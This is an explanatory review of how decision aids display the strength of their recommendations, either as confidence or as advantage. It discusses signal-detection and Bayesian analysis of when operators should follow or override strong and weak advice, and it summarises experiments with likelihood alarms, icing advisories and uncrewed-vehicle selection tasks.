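# Showing operators how strong an automated recommendation is, and whether they heed strong and weak advice differently

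## What a strength indicator shows

A decision aid is a computer system that recommends a course of action and leaves the decision to a person. Air traffic controllers, pilots and people who manage uncrewed vehicles use such systems, and some display how strong each recommendation is. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) describes an experiment in which students did a simplified version of such work. The screen shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, which may travel by land, sea or air. Each vehicle has a travel time, a fuel cost and a score for how easily outsiders can spot it, and each of these has a weight that depends on the mission, for instance 80%, 10% and 10%. Rain and other conditions along the route change the figures. The operator has 25 seconds to pick a vehicle. An aid called the Recommender lists the vehicle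 it recommends as Plan A and the other as Plan B, and the screen shows whether it is "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The students had learned in training that "somewhat" meant 60% and "highly" meant 90%.

The operator follows the recommendation by choosing Plan A and overrides it by choosing Plan B. Aids for real control rooms handle more options, but the operator faces much the same choice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a screen that shows controllers planned trajectories for all aircraft, clearances ready to review and issue, and conflict alerts with suggested resolutions.

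The Recommender is wrong on a quarter of missions, because it overlooks a condition on the route or miscalculates its effect. An operator who always follows it will make 25 mistakes in 100 missions, and one who always overrides it will make 75. Researchers call accepting wrong advice misuse and rejecting correct advice disuse. An operator can only avoid both by treating some recommendations differently from others, which requires some kind of cue. Zou and Borst (2026), in *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency*, argue that operators who cannot understand an automated system's decisions end up either following it blindly or controlling everything by hand.

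A strength indicator is a cue, such as a word, number, bar, colour or symbol, that shows recommendation strength, meaning how firmly the system backs an option. Advice is strong if it is shown with high strength and weak if it is shown with low strength, whether or not it is correct. For example, some of the Recommender's "highly confident" advice is wrong.

### Confidence and advantage

The strength of a recommendation can mean either confidence or advantage. Confidence is the system's stated probability that its recommendation is correct. Advantage is how much better the recommended option should turn out than the next best one. The two are easy to confuse because both make a recommendation look strong, but one can be high while the other is low.

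Suppose only arrival time matters and the aid recommends vehicle A over vehicle B. The table shows how many minutes A saves on average, for two confidence levels and two differences in arrival time. For example, at 60% confidence and a 20-minute difference, A saves 20 minutes six times in ten and loses 20 minutes the other four times, for an average saving of 4 minutes.

| | Vehicles differ by 1 minute | Vehicles differ by 20 minutes |
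|---|---|---|
| 95% confident that A is faster | 0.9 | 18 |
| 60% confident that A is faster | 0.2 | 4 |

A system may be 95% confident in a recommendation with one minute at stake, and 60% confident in another with twenty minutes at stake. The expected saving is more than four times as large in the second case. A bar showing confidence would therefore be longer in the first case, while a bar showing advantage, here the expected saving, would be longer in the second. An operator cannot tell from an unlabelled bar which of the two it shows. One of the air traffic controllers whom Zou and Borst surveyed had a related complaint about the predicted probability that two aircraft come too close together: "probability may not represent its level of danger very well".

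Even a labelled indicator can be read in different ways. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users mock-ups of answers with confidence ratings and asked what the ratings meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source, and one assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked. Several switched between readings during the interview. Eight chatbot users are weak evidence about trained controllers, but the word "confidence" is itself ambiguous, which is presumably why Tatasciore and colleagues taught their participants the percentages behind the two labels.

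### Where the figures come from

Some confidence figures come from a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. A typical classifier computes a score for each category and rescales the scores so that they add up to one. The largest rescaled score serves as the confidence. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a surveillance prototype that suggests whether an object is friendly or hostile and displays a likelihood with the suggestion.

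Other strength indicators come from the spread of a forecast. In *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026) had people play an electricity grid operator who must cut the power if wind is likely to exceed 50 miles per hour, since strong wind can push trees into the lines and start fires. Each chart was based on 200 simulated wind traces. If 150 of them cross the limit, the forecast probability of dangerous wind is 75%, and an aid that advised a shutdown could display that figure. Fygenson and colleagues distinguish this probability from the forecaster's confidence in the forecast, which their charts reported as "low" or "high". Even traces that lie close together can mislead if the model omits something relevant, such as the season.

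Advantage usually comes from a system that puts a value on each available action. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a neural network to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. At each step, the network estimates the total reward that will follow from turning left by five degrees, holding the heading or turning right by five degrees. The trained agent takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are 100 for holding, 90 for left and 20 for right, the advantage of holding is 10, the difference between the two highest estimates. Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing the Action Gap*, call this quantity the action gap.

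This simulation deducts 200 points for entering the no-fly zone, 50 for touching the edge of the grid and 2 for a step away from the target, so a gap of 10 equals five steps in the wrong direction. Controllers don't think in those points. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers of confidence displays to work out what their values mean before deciding how to present them, and to translate them into concepts people already have. This advice seems at least as pressing for advantage, whose raw unit is whatever the programmer chose for the reward.

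The gap also has some bearing on confidence. Bellemare and colleagues give a toy problem in which the best action beats the alternative by so little that an equally small estimation error can put the wrong action first. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes the general pattern. As the gap grows, a wrong choice does more harm, but the system is less likely to confuse the two actions. So the two kinds of strength, advantage and confidence, will tend to rise and fall together as long as the estimates are about equally accurate everywhere. But in a situation unlike its training, a system may compute a large gap from badly wrong values, in which case the large gap is no reason for confidence.

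Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, has a quantity with a confusingly similar name. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the advantage function as

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the value of simply following the system's current policy, its rule for choosing actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) glosses it as whether an action is better or worse than the typical action the policy would choose. The comparison is with an average, and the runner-up has no special place in it. Take the values 100, 90 and 20 again. If the policy picks each action equally often, the average is 70 and the advantage function gives holding a score of 30. If the policy always picks the best action, the average is 100 and the score is zero. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action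 Space* (2025) measures the function from the optimal policy in just this way, so the best action scores zero however far ahead of the others it is. The gap to the runner-up is 10 throughout. A designer who wired the advantage function of a well-trained system straight to a strength bar would get a bar that never moved.

### Forms on the display

Designers have tried many ways of putting strength on a screen:

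- Words, such as "somewhat" and "highly" confident, or hedged phrasing inside the advice itself.
- Numbers, usually a percentage. Tatasciore and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment that used odds, such as 39:1.
- Bars and scales. Cha and colleagues describe a planning display for defending a military base in which plan A and plan B appear as two circles on the same vertical scale. There is one scale each for time, coverage, fuel endurance and general capability, and the more important scales are wider and stand further left. The distance between the circles shows how much better one plan is, which makes this close to a direct display of advantage.
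- Colour. Fygenson and colleagues tested it both in an icon under the wind chart and on the forecast band itself.
- Line weight, opacity and blur. In the base-defence display, vehicles with uncertain capabilities look fainter. Blur has a drawback on charts, because it can hide where the edge of a forecast band lies.
- Icons that change with certainty. One experiment that Cha and colleagues review marked contacts with a dove for friendly and a skull and crossbones for hostile, and degraded the picture as the identification became less certain. A hollow circle in place of a filled one does similar work.
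- Order. A ranked list implies that the top option is the strongest without showing any figure at all.

Alarms can be graded in the same way. A simple alarm has two states, such as "ok" and "too high". A likelihood alarm shows how probable the danger is by adding states such as "potentially too high".

### Strength as a part of transparency

Automation transparency is display information that lets the operator see what a system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, note that in teleoperation and network design the word means nearly the opposite: a transparent technology works so smoothly that the user does not notice it.) The best-known scheme comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) adapted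 a psychological model of how people keep track of a changing situation and sorted display information into three levels. Level 1 covers the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers its projections, including their uncertainty and the likelihood of success or failure.

Strength indicators belong in level 3. Chen and colleagues add that the levels need not build on one another, and that operators short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome. A recommendation with a strength indicator and no reasons is a minimal version of that combination. Cha and colleagues explain that the model puts uncertainty in level 3 because operators who know a system's limits can anticipate trouble and plan more flexibly. The later experiments they describe nevertheless tested uncertainty as a separate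 condition, after an early study had presented projections and uncertainty together and could not separate their effects. Skraaning and colleagues call it premature to treat the model as validated, partly because different designs place the same information at different levels. It is therefore safer to treat "level 3" as a label for a kind of content than as evidence that the content helps.

Zou and Borst sort the material differently for automated drone traffic near airports, using seven categories grouped under three kinds of transparency. Operational transparency covers the proposed solution, its purpose and its expected outcomes. Engineering transparency covers the solutions the algorithm explored, the cost values it gave them and the computation. Domain transparency lies between the two and covers the physical and legal limits that bind both person and machine, such as battery range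 and separation rules.

This scheme puts confidence and advantage in different categories. The predicted probability that a drone will come too close to another aircraft is an expected outcome, so it counts as operational information. The cost values from which a path planner could compute an advantage count as engineering information, which the 12 controllers and 12 drone experts in the survey generally rated as less useful in normal operations. But Zou and Borst also predict outcomes for both the drone's old path and its new one, and one drone expert asked for a simple table comparing the two. Such a table would show the advantage in terms an operator already uses. Opinions on probability were mixed. Drone experts tended to want it, but one controller replied that "ATC does not control considering probability".

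Tatasciore and colleagues accept that confidence overlaps with level 3, but treat it as separate from transparency. A confidence figure is a statistical property of the advice and doesn't show how the system reached it, and people misjudge probabilities in ways that vary with the task. They also distinguish confidence from a warning about the surroundings, such as a note that fog may affect a vehicle's speed. With the warning, the operator still has to work out how the fog affects the advice, whereas the confidence figure applies to the final recommendation. Separating confidence from transparency also lets an experimenter vary the strength indicator and the amount of explanation independently.

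### Counting right and wrong choices

Researchers use signal detection theory to test whether a strength indicator changes what operators do. The theory was developed to measure how well an observer tells a signal from noise, and here the signal is a correct recommendation. The counts below are for an invented operator who receives 100 recommendations, 75 of them correct.

| | Operator follows | Operator overrides | Total |
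|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation correct | 66 (hits) | 9 (misses) | 75 |
| Recommendation wrong | 7 (false alarms) | 18 (correct rejections) | 25 |

The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that the operator follows, here 66 of 75, or 88%. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator overrides, here 18 of 25, or 72%. With only two options, every correct rejection is also a correct choice. With more options, the operator can rightly override the system and still pick another wrong option, a case that Chen and colleagues list separately.

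Neither rate means much alone, because anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by following everything. Sensitivity, written d′, combines them into a measure of how well the operator tells correct from wrong recommendations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The false alarm rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator follows. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means the operator follows wrong advice as often as correct advice. The response criterion, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. It measures the operator's general lean towards agreeing (negative values) or disagreeing (positive values). The invented operator has a d′ of about 1.76 and a c of about −0.30.

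Suppose the same person becomes more trusting and follows 72 of the 75 correct recommendations and 12 of the 25 wrong ones. The hit rate rises to 96% and the correct rejection rate falls to 52%. Sensitivity barely changes, at about 1.80, while the criterion moves to about −0.85. The number of right choices rises only from 84 to 85, so an indicator with this effect would barely improve the results even though it changed the operator's behaviour a good deal.

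These measures describe the operator, whereas calibration describes how closely the confidence on the display matches how often the advice is correct. In each block of 100 missions, Tatasciore and colleagues attached "somewhat confident" to 50 recommendations, of which 30 were correct, and "highly confident" to the other 50, of which 45 were correct. These rates, 60% and 90%, were the ones participants had been told to expect. Good calibration does not guarantee a useful indicator. A Recommender that displayed "75%" on every one of these missions would also be perfectly calibrated, but it would give the operator no reason to treat one mission differently from the next. A displayed advantage is harder to check in live operations, because only one of the two vehicles goes on the mission and nobody learns how long the other would have taken.

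## How much strong and weak advice should count

An operator may see "highly confident" beside Plan A and still think Plan B looks better on the map. Probability theory can be used to calculate exactly how much the advice and the map should each count, provided the operator can put a number on both. Operators rarely do this arithmetic, but experimenters judge them against the result.

### Adding the advice to the operator's own evidence

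Call the displayed confidence p. Before looking at the map, the operator should believe that the advice is right with probability p, which means odds of p/(1 − p). Confidence of 90% gives odds of 9 to 1, and 60% gives 1.5 to 1. Then the operator studies the map. The weight of what it shows is a likelihood ratio: how probable these observations would be if the advice were right, divided by how probable they would be if it were wrong. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds by this ratio, and logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum:

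log-odds that the advice is right = ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(likelihood ratio)

Suppose the operator's own evidence favours the other option by 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 1/4, and its logarithm is −1.39. Strong advice at 90% adds 2.20, so the sum is 0.81, giving a 69% probability that the advice is right. The operator should follow it despite having fairly good evidence against it. Weak advice at 60% adds only 0.41, so the sum is −0.98 and the probability is 27%. The operator should override that advice.

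The same sum gives these probabilities that the advice is right for other amounts of evidence:

| Operator's own evidence | Strong advice (90%) | Weak advice (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Favours neither option | 90% | 60% |
| Favours the other option 2 to 1 | 82% | 43% |
| Favours the other option 4 to 1 | 69% | 27% |
| Favours the other option 12 to 1 | 43% | 11% |

The label changes the best choice only when the evidence against the advice is between 1.5 to 1 and 9 to 1. Below that range, the operator should follow the advice whatever its label, and above that range, the operator should override it. On many missions, then, an operator who uses the label perfectly will choose the same vehicle as one who never reads it.

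The 4 to 1 odds must reflect only what the map shows. An operator who reads the recommendation, looks at the map and then feels "80% sure of Plan B" has already counted the advice and shouldn't add it again.

### The best response criterion

Signal detection theory turns this sum into a cutoff. Put the operator's evidence on a scale x, where higher values favour the advice. When the advice is right, x varies around +d′/2 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. When the advice is wrong, x varies around −d′/2. For two such curves the log likelihood ratio is simply d′ times x, so the operator should follow whenever ln(p/(1 − p)) + d′x is above zero. That happens when x exceeds

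c* = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

which is the best response criterion if both kinds of error cost the same. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the two standard formulas from which it also follows.

The invented operator of the previous section had a d′ of 1.76 and a criterion of −0.30. With unlabeled advice that is right 75% of the time, the best criterion would be −0.62, so this operator agreed with the advice slightly too rarely. This made little difference, because the operator chose correctly 84 times in 100 and would have done so 85 times with the best criterion. With labels, the same operator should use a criterion of −1.25 for strong advice and −0.23 for weak advice. An operator with a d′ of 3 should shift the criterion much less, from −0.73 for strong advice to −0.14 for weak advice, because better evidence of their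 own makes the advice less useful.

The formula also shows how much a label can be worth. Take 100 missions, half with strong advice that is right 90% of the time and half with weak advice that is right 60% of the time, and an operator with a d′ of 1.76. The expected numbers of right choices are:

| | Always follows | One criterion for all advice | Best criterion for each label |
|---|---|---|---|
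| 50 missions with strong advice | 45 | 45 | 46 |
| 50 missions with weak advice | 30 | 40 | 41 |
| All 100 missions | 75 | 85 | 87 |

The operator's judgement adds about eleven right choices when the advice is weak and about one when it is strong. This difference is why designers hope operators will follow strong advice and decide for themselves when it is weak. But operators would get most of those eleven without any label, and even perfect use of the labels adds slightly less than two right choices per hundred. Labels that separated good from bad advice more sharply, say at 99% and 51%, would add about five.

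Unequal costs move the criterion. Let U be the cost of following wrong advice divided by the cost of overriding correct advice. Then

c* = (ln((1 − p)/p) + ln U) / d′

If following wrong advice does three times as much harm as overriding correct advice, both criteria rise by 0.62, to −0.62 for strong advice and +0.39 for weak. The operator should now follow only advice that is more than 75% likely to be right, which rules out the strong advice in the worked example, at 69%. If overriding correct advice does three times as much harm instead, the threshold drops to 25%, and the operator should follow even the weak advice, which is 27% likely to be right.

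Changing how the operator weighs the two errors shifts both criteria equally, so the distance between them stays at 1.02 for this operator. Meyer and Kuchar similarly say that, for alarms, the best shift in the log of the cutoff depends only on how diagnostic the aid is. Experimenters seldom know how their participants weigh the two errors, but they can still compare the distance between the participants' criteria with the ideal distance.

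### Operator and alarm as one detector

Engineers usually tuned an alarm to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, instead modelled the alarm and its operator as a single detection system. They considered factories, flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alarm and a person then examines the data. They found that the usual setting was not the best one for the pair, because the result depends heavily on what the operator does with the alarm. For instance, an alarm that goes off very easily might suit an operator with time to check every alert but be useless to a busy one.

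Meyer and Kuchar later calculated how well an operator and a two-state alarm can perform together. If each has a d′ of 1, their best combined d′ is about 1.3. It would be 1.41, the square root of 1² + 1², if the alarm passed on its full graded evidence, which is the most a strength indicator could do. When danger and safety are equally common, d′ values of 1, 1.3 and 1.41 correspond to roughly 69%, 74% and 76% correct. Adding the alarm therefore raises accuracy by about five percentage points, and showing its strength would add at most about two more.

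An operator and an aid together can also do worse than one of them alone. Operators who give a poor aid too much weight do worse than they would on their own, and those who give a good aid too little weight do worse than the aid. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar review, people mostly shifted their cutoff in the right direction but not far enough, except with worthless aids, which they gave undeserved weight. The abstract of *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls shifting the cutoff too little a "sluggish" strategy and notes that earlier research had identified it as the reason operators fall short of the best possible performance.

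### What it costs to override

So far every mistake has had a fixed price. On real missions the stakes vary, and then the advantage of the advised option matters as well as the chance that the advice is right. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, set out the usual calculation, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Applied to a recommendation, it gives

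expected cost of overriding = q × (margin if the advice is right) − (1 − q) × (margin if the advice is wrong)

where q is the operator's probability that the advice is right, after looking at the map. Suppose the two vehicles will arrive 20 minutes apart, and nobody knows for certain which is faster. In the worked example, overriding the strong advice costs 7.7 minutes on average, while overriding the weak advice saves 9.1. If the vehicles are only one minute apart, the figures shrink to 23 and 27 seconds. An operator who would rather keep the aerial vehicle in reserve can then do so at almost no cost, whatever the label says.

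A small displayed advantage is not always a near tie of this kind. An expected saving of 4 minutes can come from 60% confidence and a 20-minute difference, or from 90% confidence and a 5-minute difference. If the operator has the same 4 to 1 evidence against the advice, overriding it gains 9.1 minutes on average in the first case but loses 1.9 in the second, where the operator should still follow the advice. A bar that shows only the expected saving would look identical in both cases, so operators who have evidence of their own need to see the confidence and the size of the difference separately.

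This also separates two things that people may mean when they say that weak advice leaves the choice to the operator. They may mean that the operator should use judgement, or that the operator can follow a preference. With 52% confidence and 20 minutes at stake, the expected saving is under a minute, but a wrong choice loses 20 minutes, so the operator has every reason to study the map closely. With 95% confidence and one minute at stake, the expected saving is about the same, but studying the map closely is a waste of effort, so only in this case is the operator free to follow a preference.

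Even options with exactly the same expected value may not be interchangeable. Lynn and colleagues give the example of a commuter for whom cycling and driving are both worth 25 points on average, but cycling can go much worse if it rains hard, so a cautious person will drive. Likewise, if two vehicles both take 30 minutes on average, but one sometimes takes 50 and the mission has a 40-minute deadline, the operator should care a great deal which one goes.

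### When operator and system share evidence

All of this assumes that p is accurate (a later section covers displays where it isn't) and, above all, that the operator's evidence is independent of the system's. For any given right answer, an error by one should not make the same error by the other more likely. Adding the log-odds is correct only under that condition, and decision aids often don't meet it. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the Recommender used the same map and weightings as the participants. If the Recommender overlooked the rain symbol, an operator who notices it has new evidence. An operator who also overlooks it will agree with the Recommender, but that agreement is very weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

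*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) derives a correction for overlapping evidence. It treats evidence as separate cues and defines the overlap, λ, as the share of the system's cues that the person already has. If the person and the system are equally capable, the person should multiply their own log-odds and the system's by 1/(1 + λ) before adding them. With no overlap, this is the simple sum. With complete overlap, each gets a weight of one half, so the shared evidence is counted once.

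Suppose the operator's evidence supports the advice 4 to 1 and the system is 90% confident. Adding the two log odds gives combined odds of 36 to 1, or 97%. If the operator already has half of the system's cues, the correct odds are about 11 to 1, or 92%. Economists call the failure to correct for this overlap correlation neglect. Here it makes the operator too sure, but it doesn't change the choice if both kinds of error are equally bad, because the correction shrinks both log odds by the same proportion.

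The choice can change when one party knows more than the other. If an operator has 20 cues and an aid has 10, nine of which the operator already has, the aid's log-odds should get less than a fifth of the weight of the operator's own. An operator who weights them equally gains one new cue and counts nine old ones twice. By the formula of Kong and colleagues, an operator who would be right 76% of the time alone drops to about 75% by weighting this aid equally. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), stresses how odd this is, because a person who combines evidence correctly never does worse on average for having more of it. Its medical example is a doctor who adds a test result to a recommendation that already took the test into account.

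The damage in that example is small, as it is throughout the model. As long as the person gives the system no more than full weight, double-counting can lower accuracy by at most about one and a half percentage points below the unaided level. Giving the system less weight also raises the overlap above which harm becomes possible, from 50% at full weight to 75% at half weight.

Kong and colleagues then fitted the model to an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing the answer of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. The estimated overlap was low, at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out workers ignoring it completely. Their larger error was to underweight the AI, giving it only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. However,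 the researchers measured the AI's strength on each question by sampling up to 50 of its answers, and the workers never saw the result. They could hardly have given it full weight, so the finding is weak evidence of how they would have responded to a strength indicator.

Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, had people watch a system for abnormal states with the help of an alarm, and varied how far the person and the alarm relied on the same data. As the overlap grew, the sensitivity of the person and alarm together fell, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the high-overlap conditions were probably the realistic ones.

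Two of Meyer and Kuchar's other assumptions matter for strength indicators. The first is that the operator and the organisation want the same thing. A controller who expects blame for overriding the system, but none for following it into an error, has a different U from the employer's and will rationally agree too often. The second is that the advice doesn't affect how well the operator sees the evidence. Meyer and Kuchar mention an experiment whose data suggested that it does, perhaps because people look more carefully after an alert. If a weak label makes operators look more closely at the map, d′ rises on just those missions where their judgement is useful, and the label could be worth more than the two choices per hundred calculated above.

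### Three tests

To find out whether operators follow strong advice more often than weak advice when both are equally correct, the experimenter has to compare hit rates and then correct-rejection rates under the two labels. Comparing how often operators follow each kind of advice overall is not enough, because strong advice is correct more often, so even an operator who never reads the label will follow it more. The operator with one criterion in the example above would follow 88% of strong advice and 72% of weak advice.

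In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each, and an aid then displayed 25%, 50% or 75% confidence that a target was present. With clear images, the students reported a target on about 8, 13 and 18 of 24 trials, respectively. The displayed confidence itself must have influenced them, because the false alarm rate, which covers only images without a target, rose from 26% to 40% to 63%. The increase in reports alone would not show this, since targets really were present at the three displayed rates.

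Spain and Bliss treat the extra false alarms as a drawback of showing confidence, but some may have been worth accepting. An observer who knows that three images in four contain a target ought to accept more false alarms in return for fewer misses. Testing whether the indicator improves decisions requires a comparison with people who had the same advice without it. Comparing d′ under strong and weak labels would miss the benefit. For an operator who uses the labels perfectly, d′ is 1.76 under each label, the same as before, and rises to about 1.95 only when calculated over all missions together. A small experiment could easily miss a gain of that size. Finding that operators come close to the ideal with a poor aid is not enough either. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018) found this pattern and explained that the ideal way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it.

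Operators' choices should differ more from one another when the advice is weak, even if the operators have no personal preferences. Two people with a d′ of 1.76 who both use the best criteria, but misread the map independently of each other, will choose different vehicles on about 8% of missions with strong advice and 29% of missions with weak advice. A larger spread under weak advice therefore doesn't prove that people are exercising individual judgement. Better evidence would be that each operator departs from the others in a consistent way, or that the differences cluster on missions where little is at stake. Experimenters also need to compare choices mission by mission, because totals can hide a good deal of disagreement. In the clear-image trials of Spain and Bliss, the standard deviation of the number of targets reported was 3.9 at 50% confidence, when the aid favoured neither answer,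 and 3.8 at 75%. But two people who each report a target in 12 of 24 images need not have picked the same 12.

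## The case for showing strength

Suppose an operator receives 100 recommendations but has time to check only 50 of them against the map, and follows the rest unchecked. With the mix of advice that Tatasciore and colleagues used, 5 of the 50 strong recommendations and 20 of the 50 weak ones are wrong. Without labels showing which are which, the operator has to pick 50 to check more or less at random, catches about half of the errors and makes 87 or 88 right choices. With labels, the operator can check all 50 weak recommendations, catch 20 errors and make 95 right choices.

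This saving of attention is the best argument for showing strength. The gain is about four times that of an operator who studies every mission equally closely, which was just under two right choices per hundred. The example is generous because it assumes that a check always reveals the right answer. If a check exposes only half of the errors, the labels raise the number of right choices from 81 to 85. An operator with time to check everything gains nothing in this way, so strength indicators should help most when people are busy.

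### Early experiments

In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood alarm displays. Participants' main task was tracking, or keeping a marker on a moving target. They also watched four numbers on a display and decided whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system helped them by showing how likely a signal was. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that such displays can help people divide their attention between tasks, that people use the likelihood in their own decisions, and that the extra information need not add to their load.

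The evidence was thin, however. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, point out that only four people took part and that the likelihood alarm beat a simple one only under high workload. The workload result at least fits the argument about attention, since people with little else to do can examine every case anyway.

A larger experiment with professionals followed in 2006. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter observed that operators usually know only how reliable an aid is overall, which doesn't help them decide whether to follow it in a particular case. They had 30 instructor pilots fly 28 approaches each in a moving simulator, with an aid that advised them about in-flight icing. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other fifteen also saw a graph showing the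 aid's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

Ice can make either the wing or the tail stall, and the two stalls require nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who follows a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and were less likely to follow wrong advice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A pilot who knows that the aid is unsure may follow its advice but stay ready to abandon it. Many experiments, including the one by Tatasciore and colleagues, would miss that benefit because they allow only one choice per case.

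Tatasciore and colleagues write that the pilots also reported a less helpful strategy, which was commonly to reject low-confidence advice every time, even though some of it was correct. With two options, rejecting advice is a mistake whenever it is more likely right than wrong and the pilot has no good evidence against it. The pilots did better overall with the graph even though many of them misused part of it. Teaching them what "low" meant might have improved their results further.

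### Graded alarms beside a second task

Wiczorek and Manzey compared a likelihood alarm with a simple one in a simulated chemical plant, where 60 people did two jobs at once. In one, they ordered chemicals by working out the difference between two numbers, and earned 1.5 points for each correct order. In the other, a new container arrived every eight seconds, an automatic monitor checked whether its contents were faulty, and the participant could order a repair. Participants lost 2 points for each needless repair and each missed fault.

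Half of the participants had a simple alarm that showed green or red. It showed red for 68 of every 100 containers, but only 43% of those were faulty. The other half had a likelihood alarm that split the same number of alerts into two levels, red for 16 containers (88% of them faulty) and yellow for 52 (29% faulty). Some participants in each group could also click a button to see the raw data, a picture with 15 green marks for a good container and 16 for a faulty one.

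Without the raw data, people with the simple alarm ordered repairs for about 70% of the alerts. Those with the likelihood alarm ordered them for 99% of the red alerts and 31% of the yellow ones, and made fewer wrong decisions. With the raw data, both groups made far fewer mistakes and the difference in their error rates disappeared. People with the simple alarm checked the data for 92% of the alerts. Those with the likelihood alarm checked it for 92% of the yellow alerts but only 37% of the red ones, and mostly ordered repairs for the rest without looking.

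This is the behaviour designers hope for, although the saving was modest. The percentages work out to about 54 checks per 100 containers instead of 63, because three quarters of the alerts were yellow and people still checked nearly all of those. The time saved still seems to have helped, since people with the likelihood alarm completed more correct orders whether or not they could see the raw data. They also trusted their alarm more. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people count a false red alert as a system error but are more forgiving of a false yellow one, which indicates only a possible fault.

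Checking was unusually easy in this experiment because counting the marks was quick and conclusive. Wiczorek and Manzey describe an earlier experiment in which checking still left at least a 12% chance of error, and people with a likelihood alarm gained nothing from being able to check. Real control rooms are probably closer to that case. For example, a controller who examines a doubtful conflict warning still has to predict what two aircraft will do.

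### How many levels help

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, also 2014) used the same plant to test whether another level would help. The researchers gave 44 master's students a simple alarm, one with three levels or one with four, counting green as a level. The students could not see the raw data, but after a practice round they learned how often each colour was right. The table shows the alerts in 100 containers. The numbers of faulty containers follow from the percentages the researchers set.

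| Alarm | Colour | Alerts | Faulty containers | Repairs ordered, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Red | 68 | 29 | 38 |
| Three levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 15 | 12 |
| Four levels | Red | 16 | 14 | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 6 | 1 |

The students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three levels than with the simple alarm, and fewer again with four. In the table, they made about 36 wrong decisions per 100 containers with the simple alarm, 23 with three levels and 19 with four. These figures give a fair idea of the size of the effect because the students had only the colour to go on. This time they did no better at the ordering task with the extra levels. Wiczorek and colleagues think this is because people with the simple alarm answered fewer alerts than in the earlier experiment, which left less time for the likelihood alarms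 to save.

These results slightly overstate the advantage of the likelihood alarms. A red light on the simple alarm was wrong more often than right, and both kinds of error carried the same penalty, so the best policy was to ignore it. That would have produced 30 wrong decisions, fewer than the students actually made. With three levels, the best policy was to answer red and ignore yellow, which would have produced 18. The minimum with four levels was also 18, because amber was right exactly half the time, so answering it or ignoring it gave the same total. The fourth level did bring the students closer to that minimum, apparently because most of them could see that yellow now meant "ignore this", whereas with three levels they had answered about a quarter of the yellow alerts.

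There is little sign that more than four levels would help. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) describe a 1991 experiment in which people sorted shapes into friends and foes with the help of likelihood alarms that had four, six or eight levels. People did better with the four- and eight-level alarms than with a simple alarm, but performance did not differ significantly among the three likelihood alarms.

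### Ignored warnings and missed events

Operators who stop responding to the lower levels of an alarm could miss the real events among them. The students with four levels answered only one yellow alert in 34, but the number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the three alarms. The benefit of the likelihood alarms came from fewer needless repairs, though Wiczorek and colleagues stress that missed events are the more serious error for safety.

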